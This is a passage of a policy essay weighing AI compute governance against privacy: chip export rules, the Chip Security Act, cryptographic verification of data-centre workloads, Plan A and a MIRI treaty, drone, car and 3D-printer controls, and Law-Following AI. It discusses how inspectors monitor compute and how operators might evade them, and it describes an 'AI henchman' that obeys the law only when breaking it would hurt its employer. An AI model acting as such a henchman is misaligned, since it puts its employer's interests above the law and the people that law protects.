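Owners can't read the list, so they would have to trust whoever writes it. Apple promised to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations in different countries had supplied, so one government couldn't secretly add the fingerprint of a political cartoon, though two working together might. Owners would also have to trust the manufacturer, because it could use an ordinary software update to replace the whole scheme. Outside experts could inspect each version if the manufacturer let them, but this would help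 only if every phone received the version they had inspected.

Even a check that works as described reveals more if officials can keep changing the question. One yes-or-no answer reveals little about a person, but 30 well-chosen answers are enough to identify one person among a billion, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The privacy of a privacy-preserving check therefore depends on the rules about who may change it.

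Apple's threshold would not suit a rule that must never be broken. Someone with 29 illegal pictures would have gone unreported. Apple could accept that because it wanted to find large collections without accusing innocent people. A government that feared a single dangerous training run would need an alarm at the first match, and would lose most of the threshold's protection against mistakes. To prevent the run, the chip itself would have to block it. The owner would then need somebody else's permission to use the chip, even if it kept everything they did secret.

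## Control of chip factories, sellers and data centres instead of homes

If some chips must need permission to work, most supporters of AI regulation would choose those in data centres over those in people's laptops. They propose to control the factories that make AI chips, the companies that sell them and the sites that run them. This approach, called compute governance after the industry's word for computing power, is the main reply to Premise 2. If only large sites can train the most dangerous models, a government can stop the training there and has no reason to look inside anyone's home.

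### Why chips are easier to control than programs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Togelius that people can easily copy and share algorithms, data and trained models. But AI also needs chips, which are physical objects. Joy and Togelius both thought computing lacked the features that make uranium controllable, whereas Sastry and colleagues find four features of AI chips that make them a good target for regulation.

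Large numbers of chips are easy to detect. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. Each uses about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling, so the site would need about 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes use. The power company would notice that, but sixteen H100s use only about as much power as a small workshop.

Chip sellers can also refuse to supply a buyer, but nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

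Computing power is also easy to measure, because an inspector can work it out by counting chips, without reading any programs. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a site with 10,000 of them would need at least 19 months to train Grok 4.

Very few companies make AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and only a handful of factories use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter.

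Sastry and colleagues describe twelve ways governments could use these features. These include an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies (which rent out computing power), physical limits on how many chips can work together, and a requirement that several parties agree before a risky training run can start. The co-authors disagree about which of the twelve, if any, would be desirable. They warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power.

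Their first safeguard is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, which would exempt laptops, phones and games consoles. They would also use these controls only for dangers that governments have to prevent in advance, and periodically review which technology needs controlling.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, with this exclusion, compute governance would miss some specialised models that need little computing power but could still be dangerous. Their proposal therefore answers Premise 2 for a limit on large-scale training, but not for a ban on every dangerous model.

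### Who is watched

Supporters of compute governance propose measures that differ a lot in how much they reveal. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Whom officials watch | What they learn or control |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Chip makers and large owners | Who owns how many chips |
| Checking customers' identity | Buyers, and people who rent computing power | Who uses the chips |
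| Verifying location | Data-centre companies | Where each chip is |
| Inspecting data centres | Operators and their staff | What equipment a site contains |
| Monitoring workloads | Operators, and possibly their customers | What the chips compute |
| Remote shut-off | Nobody | Whether the chips run at all |

People could argue about the order, since a student who has to show a passport to rent one chip for an afternoon might find that more intrusive than an inspection of Google's buildings. But officials can carry out all of the first four measures without finding out what anyone uses the chips for.

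### American export rules

American law already contains milder versions of several of these measures, though mainly for exports. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, changed the rules for China. It covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a faster relative of the H100. The Bureau used to refuse licences for these chips in nearly all cases, but it now reviews applications case by case when the exporter meets certain conditions.

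The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it may send China and Macau no more than half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The buyer has to check who its own customers are and keep prohibited ones from using the chips over the internet. The exporter must list any remote users based in, or belonging to companies from, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

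Astral Codex Ten points out that the people who call Plan A dystopian said nothing about these rules. The complaint is fair, but the rules differ from Plan A. The January rule loosened a near-ban, so even an exporter who disliked the conditions was better off than before. It also applies to sales to a rival country, whereas Plan A would apply to American companies at home. The rule directly affected few people, and the Bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

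Controls on buyers don't work well if a banned buyer can rent the same chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which a Chinese start-up then used remotely. The Commerce Department has since extended its rules to such rentals. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and some other countries. An operator may need a licence even for chips it already has.

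Officials thus moved from the seller to the buyer and then to the buyer's customers, each time to close a gap, as the tyranny objection predicts. So far they have stopped at companies that rent computing power on a large scale, well above the level of a hobbyist who rents one chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be regular audits of the buyer's site, a signal that reports a chip's location, or another method that reliably shows whether anyone has diverted the chip. ZDNet Korea reported in *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에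 '밀수방지' 의무화* that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

A location signal can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after four thousandths of a second, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A slow answer doesn't establish where the chip is, because the network may just be busy.

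This signal reveals to officials the address of a data centre, which is rarely secret, but from a laptop it would reveal where the owner lives. Sastry and colleagues' advice to exclude consumer hardware therefore matters more for this measure than for a register of chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but at the end of November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track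 where its chips are.

The bill was not yet law by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or a way of monitoring stocks of exported chips.

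The bill's supporters have good evidence that chips get past the present controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. American investigators have also hidden trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

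Export controls are far from perfect enforcement. They may still be worth having to slow a rival down. But if the aim is to stop anyone from ever training a certain kind of model, hundreds of thousands of missing chips are a serious failure, and governments would need to look at what the chips are used for as well as where they go.

### Inspecting data centres and monitoring their work

The simplest way to check a data centre for smuggled chips is to send an inspector. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, notes that the March bill refers to "periodic" audits. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move smuggled chips out the day before. Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion.

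An inspector can count chips but can't easily see what they are computing. A data centre that says it is answering customers' questions might be training a new model. Researchers have therefore designed ways to check the work without letting inspectors read all of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a design with roughly these steps.

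1. A device on the data centre's cables records a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data that passes.
2. The operator keeps the readable data, and the inspectors get only the fingerprints.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer.
4. The sealed computer checks that the data match the fingerprints and repeats the calculation to see whether the declared program produces the same result.
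5. It tells the inspectors only what both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the record was honest.

The operator can't fake an innocent record afterwards, because the fingerprint wouldn't match. It might still try to smuggle out the results of secret work, for instance in the timing of its messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes such hidden signals. It copies the data with passive optical splitters, which only divide the light in a cable, so neither side has to trust a processor the other side built.

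Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating, because each false record is another chance to get caught. If 1% of the records are false, checking 500 at random gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of them, even if there are billions of records. The inspectors would learn a little about 500 pieces of work and nothing about the rest.

But random checks are very unlikely to catch a single forbidden act. If one record in a billion is a request for help with a biological weapon, 500 checks have about a one in two million chance of finding it. To be sure of catching it, a person or program would have to examine every request. A limit on training therefore intrudes much less on privacy than a limit on what people may ask a model, even if both apply only to data centres.

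None of this equipment is ready for wide use. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether the light will be strong enough after a splitter divides it and whether factories can make enough of the devices. A broader Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check international agreements on AI but predicts severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, such as weapons.

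Remote shut-off needs no information about anyone, but officials could abuse it, as they could expiring licences for chips. Sastry and colleagues' idea of requiring several parties to agree would reduce that risk but slow the shut-off in an emergency.

### Plan A

Plan A uses all six measures. The AI Futures Project imagines that the United States and China adopt it around 2030 because neither trusts the other to slow down alone. Chip factories and large buyers would register and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres would have to publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove which programs they run. Cruder kill switches would be used until the chips contain cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time.

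Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would find existing AI chips. Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some text to the plan, so he knows it well but is not neutral. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the sales records of the companies that designed and made them. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of the chips. The governments would then move the chips to licensed "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other side's facilities. Alexander says that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

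The missing 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% would be at least 225,000. A government that gathered them at one secret site could train a model like Grok 4 in about two months. By 2030 the total would probably be much larger, and so would the missing amount. The plan's defenders accept this. They calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they want to finish the plan before then.

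The estimate of 98.5% may also be optimistic, because Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips alone is about 4% of its world total. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors could find them if China cooperated. If it didn't, the United States would have to rely on satellites, power records and informers. None of these methods requires searching private homes, because one untracked H100 in a basement doesn't threaten the agreement.

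Two of the plan's provisions come closer to controlling private machines. The first is a ban on new open-weight models, starting after 2030. To make up for it, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with enough chips could build something similar. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. This would keep people from depending on one company, but it would not give them a model they could run in private.

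The second provision covers consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, which would make it easier to hide enough machines for secret training, the governments might introduce cap-and-trade. They would limit the total number of ordinary chips that manufacturers could sell, and manufacturers would trade permits. Laptops would cost more, but nobody would need a licence to own one. Chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI would be exempt.

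A permit scheme covers only manufacturers, whereas the redesigned chip would limit what owners can do at home. Alexander hopes the governments can skip the redesign if the economy doesn't grow explosively.

A bigger problem for the whole approach is that it may not work for long. Alexander writes that once people can train dangerous AI on computers like those a university department owns, such agreements become impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines. He says preventing this altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and he would rather complete the plan within a few decades. Alexander, a leading defender of data-centre controls, therefore agrees with the tyranny objection about what happens if the controls have to last indefinitely.

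The plan is also vague about what the two governments would forbid inside the data centres. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan creates a world planner for AI. It says American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban "egregiously dangerous research directions", with the evidence open to the public. Another part of the exchange, *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, concedes that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

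### The treaty from MIRI researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, have drafted a stricter treaty. Plan A would let AI improve at a controlled speed, whereas the MIRI draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Countries would have to declare every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about 0.2% of what Grok 4 took.

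Sixteen H100s cost about $640,000, so hardly any private person would have to declare anything. The two limits also fit together well. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the largest cluster an owner could keep undeclared would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. By then the owner would probably have wasted a lot of money on outdated methods.

Because training methods improve, the MIRI draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training and on training models on consumer hardware. To enforce this, a government would have to know what scientists are working on and what they tell each other.

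Plan A describes a similar ban on research in "Plan S", an alternative in which countries stop nearly all progress in AI. In this scenario, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer who supports most of Plan A doubts that a taboo would be enough. He expects a tenfold slowdown to need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be much less clear than for cloning.

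Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A disagreed about whether the world needs such a ban. One commenter argued that limits on data centres would only delay disaster, since researchers would eventually publish a method that works on modest hardware, and he wanted to punish people for spreading such knowledge. Another replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case controls on data centres would already slow most of it. A Plan A co-author answered that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to stricter measures if they had political support.

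### Private life inside the data centre

The reply to Premise 2 assumes that people's private lives happen outside data centres. The LessWrong critique that asks whether Plan A is actually a deal challenges this assumption. It predicts that people will use AI to help run their businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. Nearly all of that AI would run in inspected data centres, where governments could physically access the readable text of what people write. With no new open-weight models, anyone who wanted privacy would have to use an old one. A government could then see most of what people do with their computers without inspecting any laptops.

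Plan A's answer is zero data retention for consumers, but the critic reports that the plan caps how much computing power can run without retaining data.

| Treatment of users' data | Cap in H100-equivalents | Per person, for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | one for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | one for every 80 people |
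| No zero data retention | 100 billion | about 12 each |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that the company keeps some conversations, perhaps chosen at random. If all the caps were reached, 99.9% of the computing power would have no promise of deletion. Much of that power would do industrial work that reveals little about any individual. But one chip for every 80,000 people could give them only fairly simple AI.

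These caps weaken Alexander's argument that only Plan A, which calls for zero data retention, can stop AI companies from monitoring conversations. He notes that they already read some. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the killer's chats to the police. On the critic's figures, Plan A would completely end such monitoring for only a tiny part of the AI that people use.

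The caps may follow from how inspectors would check the work. In the design with fingerprints and a sealed computer, the operator has to store the readable data for as long as the inspectors might ask for it. A company that immediately deletes every conversation can't later prove what its chips were doing. The sealed computer would keep the inspectors from reading the data, but the company would still have it, and a court or a secret service could demand it.

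The critic also observes that the plan gives each government a strong reason to keep its promises about chips, because the other could destroy its data centres, but no comparable reason to keep its promises about privacy. Kokotajlo argued that most of the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance, but he also conceded that Plan A would "still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of zero data retention.

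This suggests that the most invasive parts of the plan are not essential to it. But when another commenter objected that terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, someone who helped write the plan agreed that they probably would eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. Anyone who thinks those defences will fail will find it harder to accept the more private version of the plan.

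Other commenters thought the critic was comparing Plan A with a level of privacy that people no longer have. They argued that the American government can already get conversations with commercial AI models, and with open-weight models on rented servers, so the plan would take away only local models, which few people use. The reply was that the government can currently demand stored conversations only if it has good reason to suspect a crime. An official who wants more has to lie to a company about the reason. If governments had their own equipment in the data centres, officials could get conversations without asking the company.

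That reply succeeds if the equipment gives inspectors only fingerprints, because officials would still have to ask the company for the text, as they do now. Equipment that copies readable text would be as bad as the critic fears. The two kinds might look alike from the outside, so the public would need experts it trusts to examine them.

The critic also thinks local models matter to people who don't use them. A medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on servers it controls, and some small firms sell access to such models with strong privacy guarantees. As with encryption, if enough ordinary people use these services, a government can't treat their use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to them when they need to.

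A defender of the plan hoped that competition would protect privacy. If all companies had to share their research, they would have similar models and might compete on privacy instead. European governments that used the same AI for state secrets would also have reason to check that none of them was spying on the others. The critic doubted that governments would extend this protection to foreign citizens, and had more faith in start-ups.

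The same defender asked how likely people were to still have competitive local models throughout the rise of very powerful AI if nobody adopted Plan A. The critic thought this unlikely, because governments would probably ban them anyway, but saw no reason to stop opposing the ban.

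## Robots, drones and AI agents in private hands

A chatbot usually runs in a data centre that inspectors can visit, but a household robot works in a private home. A government that wants to control household robots has to act before they are sold, or through the robots themselves once they are in the home.

In some ways robots are easier to regulate than programs. Manufacturers have to ship them instead of offering them as downloads, neighbours can see them, and product-safety law already covers machines that might hurt someone. A robot also has to be at the place where it does harm, so a single robot can't attack a million people at once.

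But a robot's behaviour depends on its software, which people can copy like any other file. Two identical robots in neighbouring houses might run different software, one the maker's program and the other a version its owner found online, and an official who only counted robots would not learn which was which. A cleaning robot also needs cameras, often has microphones, and maps the rooms. Anyone who took control of it could watch the family, as with a phone, and could also lock a door or pick up a knife. The objection is therefore weaker against limits on how many robots people own than against control over what each robot does.

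### Drones and cars

Governments already regulate several kinds of machines that act in the world, and the rules differ in what they require the machine to do when its owner is about to break the law.

| Rule | What the machine does | Can the owner override it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone remote identification (US) | Informs people nearby who and where it is | No | In force |
| DJI's flight limits (US) | Blocked flights until January 2025, then only warned | Before, with DJI's permission; since then, yes | Voluntary |
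| Speed assistance in cars (EU) | Warns the driver or eases off the power | Yes | In force |
| Impaired-driving detection (US) | Would block or limit driving | The law provides no override | Late |
| Gun-blocking 3D printers (New York and California) | Would block the print | Not by design | Depends on whether it is feasible |

Since 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, has required most drones of 250 grams or more to broadcast an identity number, their position and speed, and usually the pilot's position. Anyone in range can receive the broadcast on a phone, but only the FAA and the police can search the register that links the number to a name. Pilots may not switch the broadcast off, and a drone with built-in equipment must not take off if the equipment fails its self-test.

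The FAA's rule that drones must broadcast their own position and their pilot's makes offenders easier to catch without stopping anyone from flying. Pilots lose some privacy, since an angry neighbour can find out where they are standing. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the rule in 2022, partly because people who fly drones in the open air can hardly expect to keep the flight secret. That reasoning would not cover a robot that broadcast its position in a bedroom. The FAA first proposed that drones also send their data over the internet to private companies, but dropped this after many objections.

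DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones Americans fly, used to block flights near airports, prisons and other sensitive places unless it gave permission. No American law required this. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that pilots should be responsible for their own flights and that remote identification had made enforcement easier. The blocks had also delayed police and rescue crews who were entitled to fly. They were still in place four days before the announcement, but they didn't prevent a DJI drone from hitting a plane that was fighting a wildfire in Los Angeles and making a hole in its wing.

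Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have had to include speed assistance. The car reads road signs with a camera or looks up the limit on a map. If the driver goes too fast, it beeps, vibrates, pushes back through the accelerator pedal or reduces the power, depending on the model. The driver can override the system by pressing harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. A driver can therefore still speed to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, or just because they are late for work.

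A 2021 U.S. law calls for new cars to detect whether drivers are impaired, without making them blow into a tube, and to prevent or limit driving if they are. The law doesn't require the car to report anyone. The road-safety agency missed its November 2024 deadline for a final standard and still had not issued one in early 2026.

Accuracy is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose Americans make 500 million car trips a day and an alcohol-detection system wrongly blocks one sober trip in 10,000. It would strand 50,000 people a day, a few of whom would be trying to escape a fire or a violent husband. If a European speed warning had the same error rate, 50,000 drivers a day would hear an unnecessary beep but could keep driving.

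The two legal requirements in force, for remote identification and speed assistance, leave people able to break the law. The simpler explanation is that people tolerate many mistakes from a machine that only warns or identifies them, though legislators may also care about freedom.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

The 3D printer is the closest of these machines to a general-purpose computer. It builds an object in layers from a digital design, and the same printer can make a toy, an artificial limb or part of a pistol. The number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some cost only a few hundred dollars, according to WTOP News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). American police recovered nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023 and reported them to federal authorities, up from about 1,600 in 2017, though these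 figures don't show how many were made with printers.

In May 2026, New York passed the first law to make 3D printers refuse to print guns. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) would bar a printer from starting any job until a program had checked the design and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers machines that cut shapes out of a block of material. To help companies write the checking program, the state may keep a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized.

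A working group first has to decide whether this is technically feasible. If the group decides it isn't, the state need not write any rules until the group changes its mind. WTOP News reports that the requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest.

California's governor signed a more cautious law on 26 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes a ban on selling printers without the block depend on ASTM International, a private body that publishes industrial standards. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the state's Department of Justice has 24 months to write its own rules, and the ban begins a year later. If the department found blocking feasible only in July 2029, the ban might not begin until mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by then, the department can stop checking, so the ban may never take effect, as *California Signs 3D Printer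 Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) points out.

The Californian law applies to people who sell 3D printers. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that it doesn't require a printer to report anyone and that owners can keep using the machines they have. Owners may have trouble selling those machines, because the ban makes no exception for second-hand printers. An earlier version would have made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Legislators removed that provision, so the final law has no penalty for owners who disable the block, although making an illegal gun remains a crime.

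Washington State considered a rule much closer to perfect prevention. *HB 2321* would have accepted a block on printing guns only if it stopped even "a user with significant technical skill" from getting around it. The bill died on 12 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). The same month, the governor signed a law that forbids people to make certain guns with printers or milling machines, News From The States reports. Bills die for many reasons, but Washington ended up punishing people for making the guns instead of requiring printers to block them.

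Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, backs the New York and California legislation but told WTOP News that a block is "not going to work". A company that sells software for comparing shapes says its method is ready, but TechRadar says people can easily defeat a comparison with known designs by changing a part's dimensions or printing it in pieces. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, says people who want to print guns can also build their own printer from widely available parts. A program that instead looks for anything gun-like could reject harmless tubes, brackets and levers.

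Someone whose printer rejects a harmless bracket will probably alter the design slightly and try again. A gunmaker can do the same, so a block that causes honest owners little trouble is also easy to evade. To prevent this, the printer would have to lock itself after several rejections or report its owner, and the Californian law requires neither.

According to Farrar in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, supporters expect most would-be gunmakers to give up if their printer blocks gun designs, because getting around the block is inconvenient. Deterring most people is a sensible aim for ordinary enforcement, but a legislature that wanted no printed guns at all would have to control old printers, home-made ones, and the sale of motors and circuit boards.

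The system also has to check every design. If the check runs inside the printer, nobody else needs to see the design. But New York's definition of the checking program also allows for an online service, which could let a company learn what everyone prints. Farrar reports fears that the list of forbidden objects will grow to include spare parts that manufacturers want to sell themselves, or protest items such as the printed whistles used in demonstrations against immigration officers. There are no plans for this at present.

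### Plan A's limits on robots

Plan A would limit how many robots there are and where they can work. In the scenario, the countries in the agreement restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. The countries also limit growth in robot and chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and companies' demand for more is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

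One purpose is to stop either side from quickly rebuilding chip factories if the agreement collapses, and another is to soften the economic shock. The plan also provides for the robots to destroy themselves, or for the other side to bomb them, if the agreement breaks down. People might accept a self-destruct device in a fenced industrial zone, but they probably would not accept one next to a child's bed.

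A fourfold growth limit would still let 80 million robots become 320 million in 2033, almost one for every American. The price of a permit would do more to keep robots out of homes. A household robot that cost $20,000 to make would cost $220,000 with a permit, so few families would buy one, and officials would not have to inspect homes. In return, the scenario gives each citizen a dividend of $45,000 in 2032. Selling all 80 million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American.

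A reviewer who supports most of the plan expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, partly because the countries would argue about what counts as a robot. A broad definition might require a $200,000 permit for a self-driving car or even a robotic lawnmower. If the definition exempted household models, a factory owner could buy 500 of them and put them to work. Officials would then need to know what exempt robots were doing, as people who raise the tyranny objection predict. Officials could probably find most of the cheats by inspecting workplaces, because 500 working robots need a lot of space, electricity and deliveries. Inspectors might miss a few robots in a garage, but those would be too few to build a chip factory.

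The United States and China would also have trouble agreeing on how many robots each could have. A limit per person would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on the number each country already had. The same reviewer was unsure about the zones. Keeping industrial robots in zones would protect privacy elsewhere, but farmers and builders outside the zones might have to do without the robots. A government that drew the boundaries would also decide which towns prospered.

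Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. The comparison works less well for robots that families buy, because a pharmacy must also record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search. A similar database for robots would show the government which homes had a robot, though not what the robot did there.

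### Penalties for the maker

Limits on the number of robots don't stop an individual robot from breaking the law. Morse, in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, predicts that governments will increasingly take action against automated systems instead of the people who use them. Her main example is TurboTax. Under her scheme, its maker would be liable for mistakes on customers' tax returns, however careful it had been, and would control any dispute with the tax authority.

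Suppose an error in a tax program reduces the tax on a million returns by $40 each. The tax authority would normally have to find and bill a million people. Under Morse's scheme, it could prove the error on one return and use a multiplier to charge the company $40 million for all of them. Legally riskier programs would become more expensive, so customers would have a reason to choose safer ones.

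Regulators might be able to police robots the same way, without surveillance. If one model of robot poured waste paint into street drains, inspectors could buy a few, test them in a laboratory and fine the maker for the whole production run, without entering anyone's home. Morse doesn't want the government to rewrite the software either, since officials may lack the skill and may not be able to understand how a modern AI system makes its decisions.

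But the maker would have a strong reason to watch its customers. Morse would let it recover money from users who gave it false information, which would require records of what they had told it. A robot company might keep video from inside the home to prove that an owner had lied. A court could demand that video even though the government had not ordered the surveillance. The scheme would also leave nobody to fine for a robot that its owner had built or reprogrammed, so it is a poor way to prevent every violation.

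Morse also worries that the company might persuade officials to interpret the law in its favour, or that officials might persuade the company to interpret it in theirs, leaving an individual customer little chance to object. Her example is Edith Windsor, who claimed a surviving spouse's exemption from estate tax after her wife died, although the federal government did not recognise their marriage. Windsor won in the Supreme Court in 2013. A company that had to pay for every mistake its tax program made would have had good reason to make the program reject her claim, and the court might never have heard the case. Morse therefore wants people to be able to challenge such decisions even when the company and the government agree.

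### Machines that refuse illegal orders

A robot could also apply the law itself. *Law-Following AI* proposes this for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses illegal orders. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its employer, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by police.

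Older proposals called for programmers to translate a few laws into code in advance. *Law-Following AI* argues that this is no longer necessary, because current systems can read laws and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. An agent could keep up with changes in the law and consult a lawyer in a difficult case. The article proposes imposing legal duties on agents without giving them any rights.

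The article's proposal is narrower than its name suggests. It gives the most weight to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law (which lets people sue over harms), and it accepts that an agent might sometimes take actions that may be illegal. The case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials, because human officials can refuse an unlawful order, and a government would lose that protection if it replaced them with agents that obey such orders. The article is unsure whether a legal requirement would be justified for private agents and household robots.

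If such a requirement did extend to homes, it would avoid much of the surveillance that worries critics, because the robot could refuse an order without reporting it to the police or anyone else. The owner could also still act without the robot, just as a customer whose locksmith refuses to open a neighbour's door can still try to break in and face the consequences. In that respect, a law-following robot interferes less than a car that won't start.

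The difference shrinks as people come to depend on machines. Human helpers disagree with one another, so someone who wants to break an unjust law can usually find one who will help, but every copy of a robot might refuse the same order. If a government banned sheltering refugees, robots across the country might stop carrying food to refugees hidden in attics the next morning. The robots' maker would also have to settle many unclear points about what the law means, as the 52 programmers did for a single speed limit.

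An owner with a strong enough open-weight model could also replace a household robot's software with a henchman. *Law-Following AI* suggests fines to discourage people from using or even possessing henchmen, and technical measures to keep them off large computing systems. The technical measures could work inside data centres. But to stop all possession at home, a government would have to lock every robot against its owner or search private computers for forbidden software. Law-following robots can prevent many crimes without surveillance, because most people won't replace the software, but perfect enforcement would require the controls that Doctorow feared.

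### A household robot and a locked house

Suppose a woman with a broken hip is looking after her six-year-old grandson. A wasp stings him and his throat begins to swell. The ambulance is 25 minutes away. Her neighbours, who are on holiday, keep an adrenaline injector in their kitchen, so she tells her household robot to break their window, fetch the injector and use it on the boy. The order looks illegal because the robot would have to break into a house, take someone's property and give the boy another person's prescription drug.

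If the maker has programmed the robot never to enter a locked house, the boy has to wait. A robot modelled on European speed assistance would warn the woman and then enter if she confirmed the order, and she could explain herself to the neighbours later. But a burglar could also get the robot to enter by confirming the order.

A law-following robot might conclude that the order is lawful after all. Many legal systems excuse a person who does a small harm to prevent a much greater one when there is no lawful way to prevent it in time. The robot would have to judge whether the emergency was real, but unlike a traffic camera, it is in the room and can examine the boy, and it doesn't have to send what it learns outside the house.

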